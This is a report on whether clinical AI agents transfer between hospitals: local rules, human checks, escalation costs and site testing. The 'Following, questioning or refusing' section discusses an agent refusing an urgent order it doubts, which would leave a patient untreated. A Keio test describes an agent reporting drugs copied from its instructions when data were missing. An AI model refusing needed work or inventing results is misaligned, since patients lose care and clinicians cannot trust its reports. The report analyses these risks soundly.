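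GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models would probably do better. The whole guide has at most about 250,000 characters, which many recent models can process at once, so a developer could now leave out the search. But a hospital has far more documents than a model can process for every question.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a retrieval assistant used throughout Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels. It opens inside the EHR, and 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations between May and October 2025. Before the model answers, the software gives it the date, the user's role, and the patient's allergies, conditions and drugs. The software then adds up to 20 of the patient's documents and can fetch ten more from a regional network. The model can also search selected medical literature.

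Griot and colleagues gave much less attention to the hospital's own procedures, which are mostly complicated PDF and Word files in French. The standard Microsoft software that prepared these files for searching did not extract their images or tables, and the team did little to improve this because they considered the documents "incomplete and secondary during clinical practice". Antibiotic doses are often in tables, as in the São Paulo guide, so the assistant could miss the rule a doctor needs.

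In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, only one of 482 conversations began with a request for a protocol, and it was about reimbursement for a drug. This is weak evidence of low demand for protocols, because the pilot gave doctors access only to patients' documents until its last week. Saint-Luc's experience shows that many staff will use a retrieval assistant inside the EHR, but it provides almost no evidence that local protocols can make such an assistant follow local rules.

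### Training on local records

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of eye care notes, cites general models' poor fit with local treatment guidelines as one reason to fine-tune.

The most encouraging result on moving a fine-tuned model comes from a study of prediction, *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024). The study took a model that Stanford had trained on the coded records of 2.57 million patients, adapted it to SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to the Boston research database, and tested it on eight tasks. With further training on local records, the model needed fewer than 1% of the training examples (patients with known outcomes for a task) to match a standard model trained on all of them.

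That figure counts only the patients whose outcomes the model can learn from for a particular task. The further training also used the hospital's other records, which a small or newly computerised hospital may lack. Even so, the reduction is large, and it suggests that much of what a model learns from one hospital's records is useful in another.

It is less clear that this helps an agent follow rules. Local records contain the right answers for a model that predicts which patients will die, but for one that recommends treatment they contain only what doctors did, including their mistakes and old habits. Rules also change. When the London intensive care unit lowered its potassium threshold to 3.6, a retrieval system would have needed one new page, while a model fine-tuned on the unit's records would have kept recommending potassium at the old threshold until someone retrained it on enough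 new cases.

### Lessons, tools and code outside the model

An agent can also learn from practice without changes to its model. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents practised in a simulated EHR, usually trying each task three times. A second model judged every step and wrote a short lesson from it, with the general logic, an example and a mistake to avoid. The lessons left out patients' identities and the addresses of particular systems. Before each step of a later task, the software found similar past tasks, picked the lesson that best matched the agent's current situation, and gave it to the agent.

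Yang and colleagues tested three models small enough for many hospitals to run themselves. Their method raised the models' average success on *MedAgentBench*'s 300 tasks from 41% to 61%. A-Mem, an older method that stores raw records of past attempts, lowered it to 30%, probably because it retrieved attempts that used similar words but involved different work. When the researchers removed matching by task from their own method, their best model's success fell from 71% to 57%.

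These results don't show that an agent can adapt to a second hospital, because the agents apparently practised and were tested in the same simulator. Yang and colleagues leave tests at several sites for future work. They suggest that each hospital could produce its own lessons in a simulator of its own systems, but many hospitals would have to build that simulator first. Using another hospital's lessons is risky, since practice in one simulated hospital made some agents perform worse in another in the ClinVerse study.

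At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, developers put the local knowledge into the agent's tools. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes four small programs that fetch data such as laboratory results and antibiotics from the hospital's database, and a fifth that estimates kidney function. The agent can call these programs without being told how Keio stores its data. They serve much the same purpose as the curly braces in Arden Syntax, and staff at another hospital would have to rewrite them. Masayoshi and colleagues expect that adapting the programs this way will work, but have not shown that it does.

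In a test on eight patients, with each request run ten times, the agent always chose the right tool and made almost no mistakes on simple requests such as the latest body weight. But when it had to count the days each patient received vancomycin after blood cultures became negative, it was wrong all ten times for some patients. In another case, when antibiotic data were unavailable, the agent reported two drugs copied from the example in its instructions. Both errors would be dangerous at a new hospital, where missing data and unfamiliar definitions are more likely.

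Turning a definition into code would prevent some of these errors. At Saint-Luc, the assistant found the right data for a bleeding-risk score but misinterpreted one item, which should count only active bleeding. If programmers write that item as code and check it once, the agent doesn't have to interpret it again for each patient. Ossowski and colleagues automated this process:

1. A language model reads a written guideline, explores the hospital's database and writes a program for one concept, such as sepsis.
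2. Another agent runs the program on about 100 patients per question for whom the right answer is available.
3. If more than 90% of the answers are right, the program goes into a library. Otherwise, the first model gets a list of the errors and tries again.
4. When someone later asks about a patient, the agent calls programs from the library.

One small model answered 38% of questions correctly without help, 41% after fine-tuning and 45% with the library. Fine-tuning worked better than the library for the simplest concepts (57% against 51%) but worse for composite ones (28% against 34%). The library is therefore more promising for composite definitions such as sepsis, which tend to vary between hospitals, but the model still answered most questions about composite concepts incorrectly.

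The written guidelines in this study were general summaries of published research, so the only information about local practice came from the test patients. The right answers for those patients came from code that experts had already written for the Boston database. A new hospital would need staff to work out the answers for its own patients. A program could also pass the 90% threshold while making serious errors. For example, if dialysis patients make up 5% of the unit, a program that is wrong for all of them and right for everyone else would score about 95%.

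### Separating shared practice from local practice

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, tried to learn local practice from past prescriptions, without reading any protocols. They used records of 90,545 intensive care stays in 149 US hospitals. For each diagnosis, procedure or abnormal test result, the system counts how often doctors gave each drug. Patterns that several hospitals share go into a common memory. Each hospital also has its own memory, which records where it differs:

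deviation = share of patients given the drug at this hospital − share given it across all hospitals

Suppose doctors give magnesium to 30% of patients with low potassium overall, but to 50% at one hospital. The difference of 20 percentage points exceeds the cut-off of 12, so the hospital's memory keeps this pattern if there are enough cases. To recommend drugs for a new patient, the system combines the two memories and then marks down drug combinations that may interact dangerously.

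HEM-Med matched doctors' prescriptions better than eight other methods did, with an F1 score of 0.45 against 0.41 for the next best. Without the separate memories, its score fell to 0.42, so separating them helped a little. About 8% of the drug pairs it recommended could interact, compared with 12% of the pairs that doctors had prescribed.

A system like this can distinguish local habits from shared ones, but it can't identify which habits are bad. If a hospital gives too much magnesium, HEM-Med will learn to do the same. Its safety check also depends partly on habit, because it penalizes a risky pair of drugs less if doctors often gave them together. This may be reasonable in intensive care, where doctors sometimes combine such drugs on purpose and watch the patient closely, but it also makes the check weakest for mistakes that many doctors share.

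Xiao and colleagues present the method as suited to what each hospital has available, but its inputs don't include a formulary. The system can infer that a hospital rarely or never uses a drug only from past prescriptions. If the pharmacy stopped stocking a commonly prescribed antibiotic yesterday, the system would still recommend it today. Giving the system a list of stocked drugs would prevent this.

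### Agents that hospitals build themselves

A hospital's staff know its rules best, so it makes sense for them to build the agent. Epic's Agent Factory is meant for this. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI agents detect early signs of cognitive decline* describes another option, Pythia, an open-source tool that automatically improves the instructions for a hospital's own screening agents.

Such tools reduce the work of writing instructions, but that may be the smaller part of the job. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes the irAE-Agent at Mass General Brigham, which looks for a side effect of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. Each morning, the agent reads notes on patients who received such a drug in the past year and lists those who seem to have the side effect. Research staff then have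 96 hours to register them for a biobank, a store of samples for research.

Writing prompts and developing the model took less than 20% of the team's effort. The rest went into getting data out of the EHR, validating the agent, showing that it was worth its cost, planning how to detect changes in its behaviour, and handling governance. In Walsh's *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents*, Gallifant calls the data systems "probably the most underappreciated part of the story". Building a set of notes with agreed right answers took about six months, with two people labelling each note and an oncologist settling disagreements.

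Understanding the local task saved the team some of this work. They had planned to analyse notes as they arrived, which would have required a new live connection to the EHR. But staff had 96 hours to register a patient, so a daily run was enough, and the team used an existing data store that updates every 24 to 36 hours. A hospital that had to warn doctors within an hour could not have relied on that data store, even with the same model and prompts.

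Gallifant and colleagues describe interviews with 20 people but no time records, so the 80% is probably a rough estimate. If it is about right, a second hospital that received the finished prompts and model would save less than a fifth of the original effort from those alone. It could probably save more by reusing the labelling instructions and some of the code, but it would still have to connect the agent to its own records and get its own approvals. The irAE-Agent also needed few local treatment rules, since it only looks for side effects. An agent that prescribes would need the same connections and many more rules.

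### When the rules are unwritten, outdated or wrong

Hospitals also rely on unwritten practice, which an agent can't look up, but staff can write it down when they build the agent. Mass General Brigham did some of this for the irAE-Agent. It gave labellers short reference sheets and a library of ambiguous cases, which helped them agree on questions such as whether a diagnosis was confirmed or only one of several possibilities. This is good evidence that a team can turn unwritten judgement into rules for one narrow task. Doing so for every task in a hospital would take far longer, and the rules would need updating whenever practice changed.

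A new doctor learns most unwritten rules by asking colleagues, and an agent can ask too. But the answer has to go into a document or a tool that the agent will consult next time. Otherwise, staff will have to keep explaining the same rule.

Outdated documents cause a different problem for retrieval. Suppose a hospital has two versions of its potassium protocol that differ only in the threshold, which is 4.5 in the old version and 3.6 in the new one. Their vectors will be almost the same, so a similarity search can't reliably rank the new version first. The developer can add a date filter, which the São Paulo guide would support because it includes version numbers and revision dates. The simplest solution is to remove the old version from the search, but someone has to know that it is out of date.

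When two current documents conflict, their dates don't show which one to follow. If the pharmacy's protocol limits an antibiotic to seven days and the intensive care unit's allows fourteen, both may have been right for the patients their writers had in mind. The hospital has to decide which one takes priority and for which patients. An agent that picks whichever passage it finds first will hide the conflict from the people who could resolve it.

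A more serious objection is that a local rule may be worse than the national guideline. Many heart surgery centres in Pereira and colleagues' survey still gave more protamine than European guidelines recommend. An agent that followed such a centre's protocol perfectly would make unwarranted variation more consistent and probably harder to remove. Defenders of local rules can reply that guidelines describe typical patients and that hospitals often have good reasons to differ. Some local rules are justified and others are not, and it can be hard to tell which are which.

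The São Paulo guide, for example, recommends the antibiotic ceftriaxone alone for adults with suspected bacterial meningitis whose cause is not yet clear. US guidelines have long recommended adding vancomycin in case the bacteria resist ceftriaxone. The Brazilian rule is reasonable if such resistance is rare in the hospital's patients, but dangerous if it is common. The table that Morales and colleagues reproduce gives no resistance rates, so an agent reading it could not tell how common resistance is. A model that had learned mostly from American sources might add vancomycin anyway. That could save lives where resistance is common, but elsewhere it would expose patients to an unnecessary drug.

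### Following, questioning or refusing

When a local rule conflicts with an agent's general medical knowledge, the agent can follow the rule, question it or refuse to act. Suppose this happens with one order each for 100 patients in a month. The local rule is right for 80 of them, for reasons the agent can't see, and out of date for the other 20. Always following the rule would give 20 patients worse treatment, while always overriding it would give 80 patients worse treatment. If the agent instead asks a pharmacist who always decides correctly, every patient gets the right treatment, but at five minutes per question the pharmacist spends more than eight hours that month answering.

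The agent can interrupt staff far less often if it asks about rules instead of patients. The 100 orders might involve only five rules. The agent could raise each rule once with the person responsible for the protocol, who would either correct it or add the reason for it, so five conversations would replace 100 interruptions. Until that person answers, the agent should usually follow the local rule if the possible harm is small and reversible, because in this example the rule is right four times out of five.

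An agent should be more cautious about following an unusual local rule when an error could be fatal, even if most such rules turn out to be right. If a typo in a protocol has multiplied a heparin dose by ten, the agent should refuse to order it and call someone at once.

None of the adaptation studies described here tested how an agent responds to a wrong local rule. The closest evidence is from CliniCARE-Bench, where all 16 systems gave definite verdicts too readily. This suggests that agents will question rules too rarely unless their developers tell them when to do so. Such instructions are easy to get wrong. Morales and colleagues told their system to consult papers and websites when the protocols had no answer, but also never to give guidance that the protocols did not cover. The system can't follow both instructions when an infection isn't in the protocols.

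An agent can also do harm by refusing an order. Bacterial meningitis can kill within hours, so a patient who gets ceftriaxone alone is much better off than one who goes untreated because two guidelines conflict. If the agent refuses and sends a message that nobody reads until morning, the delay may be more dangerous than following the rule it objected to. An agent should therefore be able to refuse an urgent order only where a doctor or pharmacist can take over immediately.

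## Do the human checks around an agent transfer with it?

An agent that knows the local rules will still make mistakes, and a doctor, pharmacist or nurse usually catches some of them before they reach a patient. So when a hospital reports very little harm from its agent, that result depends on those people as well as the agent. A second hospital that buys the agent has to supply the checks from its own staff.

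### One wrong dose in two hospitals

In this invented example, an agent drafts orders for enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. An 80-kilogram patient with a blood clot would normally get 80 mg twice a day. On Saturday evening a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. The kidneys clear the drug, so the dose should drop to 80 mg once a day. The agent misses the new result and drafts the usual order, which is twice the right daily amount and could cause serious bleeding.

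Suppose the agent drafts 10,000 injection orders a month at each hospital, and 1% have the wrong dose. At both hospitals, a doctor has to sign each order and a nurse gives the injection. Hospital A also has a ward pharmacist at all hours, who reviews every order before the nurse can give the drug. Hospital B has no ward pharmacist. Also suppose the doctor catches 50% of the wrong doses, the pharmacist catches 80% of those the doctor missed, and the nurse catches 30% of those that remain.

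| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses drafted | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the doctor | 50 | 50 |
| Left after the pharmacist | 10 | 50 (no pharmacist) |
| Left after the nurse, so given to patients | 7 | 35 |

In general, with catch rates c₁, c₂ and so on:

errors that reach patients = errors drafted × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

If one in ten of these doses causes a serious bleed, the same agent leads to about 8 serious bleeds a year at Hospital A and 42 at Hospital B. For Hospital B to match Hospital A, its doctors would have to catch 90% of the errors instead of 50%, or the agent's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.2%.

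The fivefold gap depends on the pharmacist being able to see the error. Suppose that for 20 of the 100 wrong doses, the laboratory has not yet filed the kidney result, so nobody can catch them. About 26 wrong doses then reach patients at A and 48 at B, which is less than twice as many.

It also depends on whether the pharmacist has time to look. If A's pharmacist is so busy that the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, 28 wrong doses get through, which is not much better than B. Counting the checks in a hospital's policy can therefore be very misleading, as at the children's hospital where required second checks were almost never independent.

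### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Google's image-recognition model identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

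For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Before it arrived, the nurses did some sorting themselves. They emailed normal-looking photographs in batches and usually heard back within one to two weeks, but some nurses sent worrying ones by instant message to get a faster answer. Their skill varied, and most could recognise an abnormal eye but could not judge how severe the disease was.

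Google's developers designed the model to reject poor photographs, because a guess from a blurred image could be wrong. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused more delay, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

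Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, so that only patients who needed a referral got one. This check was sensible, but it took up the time of specialists, whose shortage was the reason for buying the system. A region with no specialists to spare could install the same model but couldn't add this check.

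The later results were much better. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, with retina specialists rereading the images as a safety measure. The system found 91.4% of the patients whose sight was at risk, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was almost the same (95.4% and 95.5%). So the specialists were not obviously better than the system they were checking, though their check could still have been worth having if they caught cases the system missed.

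### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, the Duke model that later ranked patients well in stored records from Ohio, relied on nurses phoning doctors when Duke introduced it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. A nurse watches an iPad that shows a card for each emergency patient at risk, and phones the emergency doctor about any patient who is at high risk or already septic. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse follows the case on the iPad until treatment is complete.

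*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) found that the hospital's rapid response nurses did much more than this. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that many doctors were not used to taking direction from nurses, and some wanted to know why the software had flagged their patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led the team, had no good answer because the software gave no reasons. She and her colleagues started reading the patient's chart before they phoned so that they could defend the warning. They also learned which times of day to avoid and how to tell whether a doctor was willing to hear about an algorithm's warning.

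Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", and part of it was a human check that nobody had designed. A nurse who reads the chart first will probably notice some false alarms, but Elish's fieldwork can't show how many, since it consisted of 27 interviews and a little over 30 hours of observation. She also found that some staff misunderstood the tool. One nurse thought it searched for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were, a belief that makes doctors less likely to catch its errors.

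Another hospital would get the app and the written procedure, but it might have no rapid response nurses with time to watch an iPad. Its nurses would also have to learn for themselves whom to phone and when. Duke put some of what its nurses had learned into its training and documentation, so that part is easier to copy. The rest stayed with individuals, and by the time WIRED's article appeared, Sarro had moved to a different health system.

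Language models have since removed one of the nurses' difficulties, because an agent can give reasons or, like Duke's Scout, cite its sources. That should make checking faster, but a persuasive reason can also mislead. WIRED's article mentions a study in which advice from mole-classifying software sometimes led experienced doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

### How closely do staff check?

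Researchers seem to have rarely measured how carefully staff at different hospitals check the same agent's work. Recent evidence mostly covers use, which is only a rough sign of trust. In Stanford's emergency department, for example, doctors used the same AI scribe far more often in video visits than in the main treatment rooms. If trust differs that much within one department, the share of an agent's errors that staff catch in one unit may not be the same in another.

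Surveys don't settle this either. In *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), 75% of surveyed health system leaders said they rely on human validation of AI output. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents. "Human validation" could also mean anything from a pharmacist recalculating a dose to a doctor clicking "sign" on forty drafts in a row.

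A hospital can learn something from its own logs by counting how often staff change the agent's drafts. If 1% of drafts contain an error and doctors change only 0.5% of all drafts, they catch at most half of the drafts with errors. A high rate is harder to interpret. Doctors who change 5% of drafts may be catching every error and also rewording things to their taste, or they may only be rewording. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the drafts and compare them with what the doctors signed.

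Catch rates can also change over time. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement as they adopt AI. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, since a doctor who has not worked out an enoxaparin dose for two years may not notice a wrong one. If the catch rate of Hospital B's doctors fell from 50% to 30%, 49 wrong doses a month would reach patients instead of 35, even with no change to the agent.

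A more accurate agent might make its reviewers less alert, but this is a weak argument against improving it. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, doctors at B would see one wrong draft in 500. If their catch rate then fell to 20%, about 11 wrong doses would reach patients each month. That is more than the 7 expected if the doctors stayed as alert as before, but far fewer than 35.

### Handing over a case needs someone to take it

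Escalation means that an agent passes a case to a person instead of finishing it. Its value depends on how soon the person responds, not only on how the developer sets up the agent.

Suppose a night pharmacist needs six minutes on average to deal with each case that an agent hands over, and so can handle ten an hour. Queueing theory gives the average wait before the pharmacist starts on a case, if cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others:

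average wait = cases per hour ÷ [capacity × (capacity − cases per hour)]

With five cases an hour, the wait is 5 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. With nine cases an hour, it is 9 ÷ (10 × 1) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes. A related formula covers two pharmacists who share one queue.

| Cases handed over per hour | Average wait, one pharmacist | Average wait, two pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 24 seconds |
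| 9 | 54 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

An agent that hands over nine cases an hour would work well at a hospital with two night pharmacists. At a hospital with one, patients would wait most of an hour for decisions the agent flagged as too risky to make alone. If the agent handed over ten cases an hour, the single pharmacist would never catch up. Real waits would be longer because pharmacists have other work.

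An agent with the same settings can also hand over more cases at one site than at another. Google's system in Thailand in effect handed over each photograph it rejected, and it rejected more when the room was dim. An agent that escalates whenever a laboratory result is missing will do so more often where the laboratory is slow, and a small hospital with a slow laboratory may well be short of pharmacists too.

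Sometimes the handover to a person fails. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had to relaunch a chatbot on its service desk. Its chief information officer, Denise Zabawski, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25* that the hospital had not set up the right processes and "the opt-out portion failed", presumably meaning the way for users to leave the chatbot and reach a person. The result was poor customer service, but a similar failure on a ward could leave a patient untreated.

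### Putting a price on each kind of mistake

*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proposes making the choice explicit by testing agents on short simulated episodes in which something changes partway through. In one, a patient writes that their shortness of breath has got worse since a change of medication. An agent that gave a polished, medically correct reply would do badly if it did not also pass the case to a clinician. Two qualified people would independently decide what the agent should have done in each episode, and a third would settle disagreements.

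The score for escalation is:

U = (u_TP × TP) + (u_TN × TN) − (c_FN × FN) − (c_FP × FP)

TP is the number of cases the agent correctly handed over, and TN is the number it correctly kept. FN is the number it should have handed over but didn't, and FP is the number it handed over needlessly. Each u is the value of a right decision, and each c is the penalty for a wrong one. The evaluators have to declare the u and c values before the test, and the clinical governance group responsible for the task reviews them.

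Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need a person's decision. For simplicity, right decisions score zero, so the agent with the lower total penalty is better. Both hospitals set the penalty for a missed escalation at 50. The penalty for a needless escalation is 1 at Hospital A, where it takes a few minutes of the ward pharmacist's time, and 5 at Hospital B, where it wakes the only doctor.

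| | Cautious agent | Confident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | 2 | 10 |
| Needless escalations | 200 | 40 |
| Total cost at Hospital A | 300 | 540 |
| Total cost at Hospital B | 1,100 | 700 |

A should choose the cautious agent and B the confident one. The cautious agent avoids eight misses but causes 160 extra interruptions, so it is the better choice only where a miss does more than 20 times as much harm as an interruption. Many people will be uncomfortable that B accepts ten missed cases. B's managers could reply that a doctor woken 200 times will start to ignore the calls. They could also hire a night pharmacist, which would reduce the harm from each interruption and make the cautious agent the better choice for B.

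Yao and colleagues have published a method without results, and they say it does not measure clinicians' workload or patients' safety. Their formula has a weakness for this purpose because it penalizes every needless handover equally. In the pharmacist's queue, going from five cases an hour to nine made everyone wait nine times as long, so the later interruptions added far more delay than the first ones. A hospital could partly correct for this by setting the penalty to suit its busiest hours. It would also need its own staff to judge which cases the agent should hand over, since a question for a specialist at one hospital may be routine for a ward doctor at another.

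### What hospital technology leaders said in 2026

Several US hospital leaders described their own limits and conditions to reporters in autumn 2026. They spoke as individuals, and people who agree to such interviews are not a representative sample.

Some health systems are still refusing or delaying AI tools. The technology chiefs of Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, an Indiana health system, were among those who said there are uses of AI they won't yet deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*). Mass General Brigham has built its own agent, so inexperience doesn't explain its refusals. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features and planned to introduce AI gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Holding off makes sense if the same doctors and nurses would have to check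 the output of all 50.

Others accept a tool if they can stop it. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026), several leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, explain why they now design the off switch before launch. An off switch only helps if staff can take the work back, so a hospital that has cut its night staff because the agent does their work can't safely use one at night.

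Rohit Chandra of Cleveland Clinic said that today's AI is "probably the most immature version that we're going to see", and that organisations need room to experiment and must accept some failures. Philip Payne of BJC HealthCare in St. Louis, who spoke at the same conference, saw a "real danger" in treating medical AI as new and overlooking decades of research, Kayser (2026) reported in *AI Chief*. They can both be right, but the experiences at Duke and the Thai clinics support Payne's point in particular. A hospital that starts using an agent in 2027 could also face suspicious doctors and overloaded specialists, and it can read about those earlier problems before it starts.

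Accuracy was not always the reason for dropping a tool. Health systems gave up some products because patients ignored them or because Epic had made them redundant, according to Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*. The examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. Muhammad Siddiqui, Reid Health's chief information officer, had said earlier in the year that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start", in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*

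Deepti Pandita, chief AI officer at UCI Health in California, expects the human check to become optional. In *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a report from Qventus, which sells hospital automation, she said her hospital still requires a person in the loop but is rewriting its rules because future rules may not. In the enoxaparin example, removing every reviewer would let all 100 wrong doses reach patients at both hospitals. To keep harm at its present level, Hospital A would need an agent that gets at most 0.07% of orders wrong, while Hospital B would need one that gets at most 0.35% wrong. Hospital B, which has the weaker checks, could therefore drop them sooner without becoming less safe than it is now.

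## What should be tested before an agent is used at a new site, and by whom?

Before a hospital relies on an agent, someone has to find out how often it makes mistakes there. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence should come mainly from many other hospitals or from the hospital itself. The debate began with prediction models, but most of it applies to agents too.

### The case for testing widely first

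External validation means testing a tool on patients whose data its developers did not use to build it, usually at another hospital. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* (2020), a list of 20 questions about medical AI, advises developers to plan for these tests and ideally to let independent investigators run them. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool meant to be used outside the place where it was developed.

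Tests run by a single hospital can miss problems. A model may have learned a shortcut that works only in the hospital where it was developed, and more tests there will not expose it. A hospital that has already paid for a tool has a motive to judge it favorably. And some errors are so rare that no single hospital will see enough of them to measure their rate.

Developers often skip the recommended testing at other sites. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on AI that predicts lung and breathing problems around surgery. Only nine had tested a model at another institution.

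Passing such a test isn't conclusive either. *From bedside to bench* says that no tool is fully validated, because patients and care keep changing. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people can mistake "validated" for approval to use a model on patients.

### The case for testing locally

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks working everywhere is the wrong goal for many tools. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he separates models based on biology from models that depend on how a hospital operates. A formula that estimates the risk of heart disease from physiological measurements should work everywhere. A model that predicts readmission depends on discharge planning and follow-up care, and Shah would be suspicious if it worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He wants hospitals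 to share "recipes" for training and testing local models instead of the models themselves.

Joseph Futoma, who helped build Sepsis Watch, and his colleagues argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020) that if journals and regulators demand that every tool work everywhere, they may reject tools that would help patients in one hospital. Futoma and his colleagues would rather know when, how and why a tool works. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care, provides some evidence for local models. Simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere.

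Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go furthest, arguing in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing afterwards. They argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Staff in different hospitals also respond differently to the same recommendation, which a test on another hospital's records can't show.

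Shah's argument is weakest where it separates biology from operations. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays, which sounds like a purely biological task. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the images on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. Models for heart disease, Shah's own example, don't always work as well elsewhere either. In a test of 104 of them on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and differences in the mix of patients explained only about a third of the drop.

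The recipes are also hard to use in practice, because a hospital needs data and skilled staff to follow one, and hardly any hospital will train its own language model. For an agent, the most useful recipe would probably be a set of test cases with instructions for grading the answers.

Hospitals should test agents repeatedly on site, but they also need external validation, which Youssef and colleagues want local testing to replace. A hospital choosing among ten agents cannot run ten local trials, and results from other sites can show which two are worth trying. Youssef and colleagues also write that local tests can "robustly assess" fairness, but a hospital that treats 30 patients a year who speak a certain language has too few to do that for them.

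Youssef and colleagues cite Van Calster's paper in support, but Van Calster and colleagues recommend both wide and local tests. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. From the spread of the results, they estimated that deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number the model predicted. The wide test showed how far a new hospital might be from the average, but finding that hospital's own result would take a local test. I find their recommendation to use both the most convincing answer to the dispute. It also suits agents, because a developer can test their general skills anywhere, but their local steps can fail for reasons specific to one site.

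### A test in five stages

A hospital can run the local test in stages, starting with those that cannot hurt anyone. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in an advisory on AI for heart and stroke care, recommend matching the testing effort to the risk. An agent that summarises notes for a nurse therefore needs a shorter test than one that orders drugs. The potassium agent described earlier is the example here.

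| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare procedures with the original site | Different thresholds, permissions, staffing and drug stocks | Differences nobody mentions, and how much each one matters |
| 2. Replay past cases | Wrong codes or units, missed local rules, poor medical judgement | Late data, staff reactions, recent changes in practice |
| 3. Run a silent trial | Broken or slow data feeds, and how much work the agent would create | What happens after the agent acts |
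| 4. Let the agent draft for approval | How staff respond and which errors they miss | How safe the agent would be without them |
| 5. Widen what it may do | The results of its own actions, including for patients | Very rare harms, until one happens |

Someone who does the task at the new hospital should compare procedures with someone from the original one. They compare what triggers the task, what data is available, which actions are permitted, who approves them and what counts as success. They should also watch nurses and doctors at work, since a written protocol may be out of date. For the potassium agent, they might find that the new hospital treats potassium levels below 3.6 instead of 4.5 and lets nurses give potassium under a standing order. The comparison may take only a few days, and it can prevent a bad purchase before anyone connects the software. The testers then write at least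 one test case for each difference.

**Replaying past cases** tests the agent on old records in a copy of the EHR, with each record cut off at the moment the task began. The cutoff is hard to get right because results are filed later than samples are taken. A nurse may draw blood at 6:00 and the laboratory may file the result at 7:10. If the testers sort results by sample time, an agent whose task began at 6:30 will see a result that no doctor had yet, and its performance will look better than it is.

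Clinicians then judge the agent's orders, preferably without knowing whether a doctor or the agent wrote them. They shouldn't just compare the agent's orders with doctors' past orders, because those include mistakes and outdated habits.

The testers should also alter some cases, for example by removing a kidney result or filing the newest potassium result under the code for bedside tests. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice medical questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The questions needed the same reasoning as before, but the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. Those models are now old, but the method is still a good way to test whether an agent relies on a familiar pattern.

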